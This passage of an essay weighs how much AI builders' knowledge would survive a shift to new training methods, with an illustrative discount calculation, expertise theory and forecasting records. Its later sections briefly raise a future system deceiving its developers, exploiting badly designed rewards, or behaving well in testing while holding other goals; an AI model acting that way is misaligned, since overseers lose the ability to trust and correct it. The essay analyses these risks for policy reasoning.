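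Alexander expects such a shift to make little difference to the pace of progress. He argues that labs will keep enlarging language models while this works, and that if it stops working, they will try alternatives researchers have already proposed and progress will continue at about the same rate. If he is right, a builder could predict a successor's abilities fairly well from today's trends while knowing nothing about its design.

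AlexNet is a counterexample, because it lowered the best ImageNet error rate about four times as much as the previous year's winner had.

Byrnes expects a much bigger change than the move from LSTMs to transformers. He thinks the next method could train a human-level system on something like a single gaming graphics card, which would make today's scaling laws irrelevant.

In June 2025, Byrnes answered the objection that somebody would already have found a method that good by noting that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. Williams notes that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026. The example still shows that an important discovery can take a very long time. But the proof weakens Byrnes's separate claim that language models will help to find the next method only in the way that earlier research tools such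 as Google did.

Builders may also have less time to relearn than in the past. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Labs now have the computing power ready. Byrnes guesses that a new method would need at most about 30 person-years to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. If either is right, the first very capable successors could arrive while even their builders are beginners with the method.

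### What builders have had the chance to learn

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson can judge between experts who disagree. In one of his examples, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears somebody nearby describe the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the description, but loses it on seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, because a good witness needs the opportunity to know as well as the ability.

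Builders have had an excellent opportunity to learn about language models, but nobody has had that opportunity with a successor that doesn't exist yet. Builders' views of a successor aren't complete guesses, though, because it may share parts with present systems, and they can reason from those.

Goldman also proposes that an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. An expert must also know a substantial amount, however little others know, so the best-informed person in the world about brain-like AI could still not be an expert on it.

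The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with its practitioners. Frontier builders are ahead of well-informed outsiders mainly in contributory expertise. Nobody can have that expertise in a method that no one has got to work, so builders' lead should be smaller on successor systems.

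Builders see unreleased models, but Narayanan and colleagues estimate that this puts them at most a few months ahead of everyone else, which matters little in a three-year forecast. This lead matters more if progress has sped up since they wrote, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. Narayanan and colleagues also argue that extrapolating a trend takes little technical skill, and that business and social conditions matter at least as much as technology. They give the example of self-driving cars, which insiders repeatedly expected too soon.

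AI companies' incentive to exaggerate is a further reason for caution. *The case for AGI by 2030* compares asking AI companies about AI to asking the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. One commenter objected that carmakers would exaggerate to win government support, and another preferred to ask the carmakers' technicians, ideally off the record. AI companies have this incentive for both present and future systems, but outsiders can test a released model within days, while a claim about a successor may go unchecked for years. Even honest builders would be a poor source on a successor that differs from current systems as much as aircraft differ from cars.

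Builders can also be misled by the part of the work they see most. Lambert (2026), who builds models himself, tries to explain in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* why top researchers expect AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks they are extrapolating from rapid gains in engineering. He agrees that models will soon be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips, but doubts that this will make the models themselves very different.

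### An illustrative discount

A rough calculation shows how the chance of a shift and the loss it causes combine. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose that shifts arrive at random, about once every ten years, and that 40% of a builder's relevant knowledge survives one. The chance of no shift in *t* years is e^(−*t*/10). Ignoring repeat shifts, the expected carry-over is:

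e^(−*t*/10) + (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) × 0.4

After three years this is 0.741 + 0.259 × 0.4, or 84%. After ten years it is 0.368 + 0.632 × 0.4, or 62%. If each further shift also destroyed 60% of what was left, the ten-year figure would fall to 55%, while the three-year figure would hardly change.

The result depends heavily on how much knowledge survives a shift:

| Share that survives a shift | Carry-over after 3 years | Carry-over after 10 years | Carry-over if a shift is certain |
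|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 43% | 10% |
| 40% | 84% | 62% | 40% |
| 70% | 92% | 81% | 70% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

On these assumptions, the chance of a shift in methods within three years is only 26%, so a question to a builder about what AI will be like then is probably about systems much like today's. If the question is about a successor built by a different method, the shift is a given, and the builder's answer should be discounted much more, whatever the date.

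Using Lindy's Law instead of a constant rate changes little. With 40% surviving, it gives 85% after three years and 68% after ten.

The past cases only weakly support the ten-year average. They come from several fields and aren't a fair sample. Even a fair sample of this size would leave a wide margin of error. If one field had five random shifts in 50 years, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap between shifts would be about 4 to 31 years. Carry-over after ten years could then range from 45% to 83%.

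### Training costs and a system's goals

The share of builders' knowledge that survives also depends on the question. Much of what they know about training costs has little to do with a model's design. They know what chips cost, how often chips fail, and how to extrapolate from small experiments. A new method would change the numbers in their scaling laws, but they could fit new ones, and the first large training run would soon show whether their estimate was bad. For questions about training costs, 70% seems a reasonable guess at the share that survives for many successor systems, though it would be far too high for a system that trains on one graphics card.

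For questions about a future system's goals, 10% may be closer. Builders' knowledge comes from observing models trained largely to imitate people, and a successor might learn in some other way. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes* (2026), the interviewer says he approached Byrnes to ask whether he should worry less, after noticing how capable Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become while remaining friendly and open to correction. Byrnes still expects superintelligence to be ruthless, because he expects it to come from a different kind of system. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how much we can infer about later systems from current AI's good behaviour, which Patel calls an important crux of their debate.

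Mistakes about a system's goals are also harder to discover than underestimates of training costs, which show up in the bill. A company that misjudges a system's goals may see nothing wrong in testing, because a system can behave well for many reasons, including never having had the chance to misbehave.

The 10% figure could be too pessimistic. In 2013 researchers found that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and they have since found similar weaknesses in every major network design. Knowledge of how systems exploit badly designed rewards may last just as long.

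Builders also know much less today about a model's goals than about its costs. They can measure the cost of a training run to within a few per cent, but nobody can yet measure a language model's goals with anything like that precision. Even if most of what builders know carried over to successor systems, they would have limited authority on those systems' goals.

### Critics and forecasters lose knowledge too

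Giving a builder's view less weight means moving towards the estimate one would have made without it. Suppose a builder puts the chance that a future system will deceive its developers at 5%, and a policymaker would otherwise have said 20%. If the policymaker gives the builder's view a weight of 40%, the combined estimate is:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

If the builder had said 50%, the same weight would have given 32%. The discount therefore weakens a builder's warnings as well as their reassurances. Hinton and LeCun both spent decades building neural networks, yet Hinton warns that AI could endanger civilization and LeCun puts the chance of such a catastrophe at close to zero. Their shared experience can't have settled the question for both of them.

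The policymaker must base the 20% on some source, and a shift in methods would devalue other people's knowledge as well as the builders'. A critic who has spent years documenting the mistakes of language models has learned little about a system of another kind. Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores need the trend to continue, though they can do well when it does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark, against an actual score of 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. Those forecasts looked only about a year ahead, and no change of method on the scale of the transformer occurred in that time.

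A 2022 tournament tested longer-range forecasts by 169 participants, who were either domain experts or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at four milestones that AI had reached by 2025. The superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

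The experts did better, even though developers had meanwhile begun training models to reason. But they too had thought most of these outcomes unlikely. Domain experts are also not necessarily builders. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. In both groups, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

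Williams adds that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI's development up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo is known for forecasting, not for training models, so his success suggests that hands-on skill isn't essential for this kind of prediction. Williams doubts that AI will transform the world as quickly as Kokotajlo expects, but he thinks sceptics should admit that people like Kokotajlo have been right about the direction of progress.

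A good record on short-run questions may not extend to larger ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. Policymakers can't yet use short-run accuracy to decide whether to trust the worried or the unworried experts more about that risk.
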